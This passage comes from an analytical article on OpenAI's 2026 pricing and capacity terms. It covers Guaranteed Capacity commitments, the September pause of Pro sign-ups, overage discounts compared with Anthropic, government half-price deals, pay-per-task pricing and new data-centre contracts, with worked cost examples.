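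OpenAI also planned for ChatGPT, Codex and Work, its tool for office tasks, to start sharing one allowance in December, counted in tokens (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). The change covers the Business plan as well as Plus and Pro. OpenAI had not disclosed how large the allowance would be. A Guaranteed Capacity contract, by contrast, fixes the customer's balance for at least a year.

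### Did the guarantee hold?

Altman had promised in May to keep enough capacity for ChatGPT, Codex and committed customers. In September OpenAI had to choose, and it turned away new $200 subscribers but kept selling API access and enterprise accounts, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*. It had also given Astra first to a handful of enterprise customers, to gain time to add capacity. Osmonbekov doesn't say whether any of these customers had bought Guaranteed Capacity.

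The choice made commercial sense. If a $200 subscriber uses tokens that would cost $2,000 at API prices, OpenAI earns ten cents per dollar of usage, compared with 85 cents from a business with a 15% discount. A company short of compute would therefore stop selling the flat-rate plan first, whether or not it had guarantees to honour.

It is much less clear how committed customers fared in those weeks. The press reports on the pause discuss subscribers and give no committed customer's account of its service. OpenAI's status page is little help, because it reports availability "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types", according to a notice on OpenAI's *Issue with ChatGPT subscriptions*. Suppose committed customers send a tenth of all requests, and OpenAI fails to serve 5% of theirs but only 0.1% of everyone else's. Overall availability would be

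1 − (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%) ≈ 99.4%.

The page would show the same figure if OpenAI failed 0.6% of everybody's requests. Only the customers' own logs could show whether OpenAI kept its promise, so the pause isn't evidence either way.

Some customers couldn't have used Astra even with all the capacity they wanted. In August OpenAI had held the model back because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. After the launch, Microsoft offered Astra in 26 Azure regions, but the six deployments that kept processing within a particular zone were all in the US. A European company that had to keep its data in the EU could not run Astra on Azure, however much it had committed to spend. A buyer who signs mainly to get the newest model should therefore ask what happens to the commitment if that model arrives late or isn't available in its region.

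The September shortage supports Altman's forecast, though only for a popular new model on a generous flat-rate plan. OpenAI did not raise Astra's API price, and twelve days after the pause it released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI had paused new Plus subscriptions before, in November 2023, after a successful launch at its first developer conference.

### When the commitment runs out early

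A customer that grows faster than expected can use up its commitment before the contract ends. The price it then pays depends on the provider, according to a report by The Information that the newsletter writer Michael Parekh summarises in *AI* (2026). Managers at three software companies that buy from both providers told The Information that Anthropic ends the discount as soon as a customer reaches the amount in its contract, so the customer has to sign a new agreement or pay more. One manager described getting calls and emails from Anthropic's sales staff "the second you hit the cap".

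OpenAI lets customers keep the discount for the rest of the calendar month and the following month while they negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually apply theirs to all additional usage until the agreement ends, according to NPI Financial, which helps large companies negotiate software contracts.

The same managers said the discount was around 15% off list price. This is one of the few public figures for commitment discounts, but it seems to describe Anthropic's contracts, and Parekh's summary doesn't link it to Guaranteed Capacity.

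Suppose a customer commits to $8.5 million worth of usage at list price in a calendar year and gets 15% off, so it pays $7.225 million. It uses $1 million worth a month, so it runs out in mid-September. It needs another $3.5 million worth for the rest of the year but signs no new agreement. The table assumes the same discount for every provider.

| Terms after the commitment runs out | Cost of the remaining usage | Cost of the year | Effective discount |
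|---|---|---|---|
| Discount continues (usual cloud practice) | $2.975 million | $10.2 million | 15% |
| Discount ends after October (OpenAI) | $3.275 million | $10.5 million | 12.5% |
| Discount ends at once (Anthropic) | $3.5 million | $10.725 million | 10.6% |

OpenAI's leniency is worth $225,000 to this customer. It also improves the customer's bargaining position, because the customer has six weeks to compare offers at no extra cost, whereas it loses $150,000 in discounts for every month it negotiates with Anthropic.

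But committing too little is still far cheaper than committing too much. If the customer had committed to $12 million worth of usage and needed only $8.5 million, it would have paid $10.2 million instead of $7.225 million, a loss of $2.975 million. A commitment $3.5 million too small costs it $525,000 with Anthropic and $300,000 with OpenAI. The previous section's case for a cautious commitment assumed that buyers pay list price for overage, so these terms strengthen it.

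For a Guaranteed Capacity customer, losing the guarantee could be worse than losing the discount. OpenAI ties access to spending, and the public terms do not specify whether guaranteed access lasts until the contract ends or only until the money runs out. If it lasts only until the money runs out, the customer in the example would have no guarantee from mid-September to December, just after it had used more than planned. A buyer should make sure the contract guarantees access for the full term and specifies the level of access.

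Parekh attributes Anthropic's strict approach to its lead in sales, its shortage of compute and its wish to show investors high margins before going public. More than 100 companies had each spent over $10 million with Anthropic in the year to June. The shortage is probably the best explanation, since a provider with too few machines has little reason to sell unlimited extra usage at a discount. OpenAI was also short of machines, but it was trying to win customers back. One of them was CodeRabbit, which reviews software code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI. Its main supplier had changed from Anthropic to OpenAI over the previous six months.

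### Half price without a commitment

On 10 September, the day it paused the $200 plan, OpenAI also offered half-price usage to every level of government in the United States. Its agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments can get the same terms. Agencies don't pay the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, which saves an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year regardless of usage. The GSA confirms that the agreement requires no minimum order or spending commitment. The offer covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI Academy's *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026).

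California followed on 4 December with a statewide agreement on the same terms, which OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. The state's attorney general had sued OpenAI the month before. California's agencies already qualified for the September offer, so the agreement probably affects their purchasing process more than their prices. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California had agreed a half-price deal with Anthropic in the summer, and that Anthropic offers US governments in general 40% off.

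These terms are far better than those a typical large company gets. Suppose an agency and a company each expect to use $1 million worth of tokens in a year but use only $600,000 worth. The agency pays $300,000. The company, which committed to the full $1 million in exchange for a 15% discount, pays $850,000, or $1.42 for each dollar's worth of tokens it used. OpenAI has promised the agency its discount for 27 months, longer than a two-year Guaranteed Capacity contract, but the agency can leave at any time.

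OpenAI evidently had reasons other than commitment for the government discount, since governments would get the smallest discounts if commitment were the main criterion. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and the new offer covers a workforce of about 23 million. Agencies that build their work around ChatGPT now may keep using it after the discount ends, and Anthropic was competing for the same agencies.

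OpenAI may even lose money on some of this usage. In the first quarter of 2026, its direct costs were 61 cents for every dollar of revenue, more than the 50 cents that an agency pays for a dollar's worth of tokens. The 61 cents includes the cost of free ChatGPT users, though, and OpenAI's models have become cheaper to run since then. The discount looks like a marketing expense, so it is a poor guide to what flexibility would cost a business.

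Businesses could sometimes get large discounts without a commitment. Parekh reports that OpenAI halved the price of new models for customers who reached them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. By comparison, 15% is a small discount for promising to spend millions of dollars. A company that only wants cheap tokens has reason to look at such offers before signing a multi-year contract.

None of these offers guarantees capacity, which matters little to an agency whose work can wait until the evening. Other customers get bigger discounts without committing to anything, so for the lunch-ordering company the main value of a commitment has to be guaranteed access at midday.

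### Paying only for completed tasks

OpenAI has also begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. The business software company Salesforce and other companies are starting to charge this way too.

Suppose 1,000 people try to order lunch, and each attempt takes five requests at two cents. The tokens cost $100. If 800 of the attempts succeed, a price of 12.5 cents per completed order (an assumed price) comes to the same amount. The two arrangements differ when conditions change:

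| | Paying for tokens | Paying per completed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts, 800 completed | $100 | $100 |
| 1,000 attempts, 600 completed | $100 | $75 |
| 500 attempts, 400 completed | $50 | $50 |

Under a $100 spending commitment, the company would owe $100 in every row, so it would bear the risks that the assistant performs badly and that fewer people want lunch. Payment by result moves both risks to OpenAI.

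Payment by result also gives OpenAI a reason to serve requests, since it earns nothing from those it refuses, but the reason is weak when other customers would pay more for the same machines. If OpenAI turned away 200 orders in a busy hour, the lunch company would save $25 in fees, while the restaurants would lose $3,000 in sales at $15 an order. A company with urgent work would still need guaranteed capacity, which it could combine with payment by result if OpenAI agreed.

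The parties also have to define a completed task. If a customer gives up and closes the chat, a support system might record the conversation as resolved. Tokens are easier to count, which may be why OpenAI has offered this option only to some of its major customers.

### New supply after May

OpenAI kept signing contracts for more capacity during the shortage. In August it leased a 10 GW data centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is due to provide more capacity than was planned for the seven Stargate sites combined. The 1.2 GW site in Abilene took over two years to get close to completion, so a campus about eight times as large is unlikely to reach full capacity before May 2029, when the longest Guaranteed Capacity contracts signed at launch expire.

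In November, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips, signed a smaller contract to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). This is about 24% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had in 2025, but OpenAI's capacity tripled that year. If it tripled again within a year, to 5.7 GW, it would grow by an average of 317 megawatts a month, and TensorWave's machines would cover about six weeks of that growth.

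The contract could still support many customer commitments. In 2025, OpenAI had about $10.5 billion in annualised revenue per gigawatt. At that ratio, 457 megawatts would bring in $4.8 billion a year, as much as 400 customers spending $12 million each, though OpenAI needs part of its capacity for other uses.

The 10 GW of custom chips that OpenAI plans to deploy with Broadcom could add much more capacity. Osmonbekov lists them, along with the Nvidia and AMD agreements, among the new capacity that OpenAI has arranged from the second half of 2026 onwards. The deployment is a long programme that starts then, so the chips could help in the last weeks of 2026 only if the first machines were already running.

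### A second allocation?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a second allocation of Guaranteed Capacity by early December 2026, or to have named a customer who bought the first. It hasn't announced that the first allocation sold out either.

Demand may have been weak after the price cuts, or OpenAI may have lacked the capacity to sell more. The September shortage would have been a good time to advertise guarantees, but each new one would have taken machines from customers OpenAI was already struggling to serve.

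The lack of named customers is weak evidence of low demand. OpenAI often quotes customers at launches, as it did with Replit in July, and a well-known buyer would have been useful publicity. But a company that has committed tens of millions of dollars to one supplier may not want to reveal this to its competitors or to other suppliers it negotiates with.
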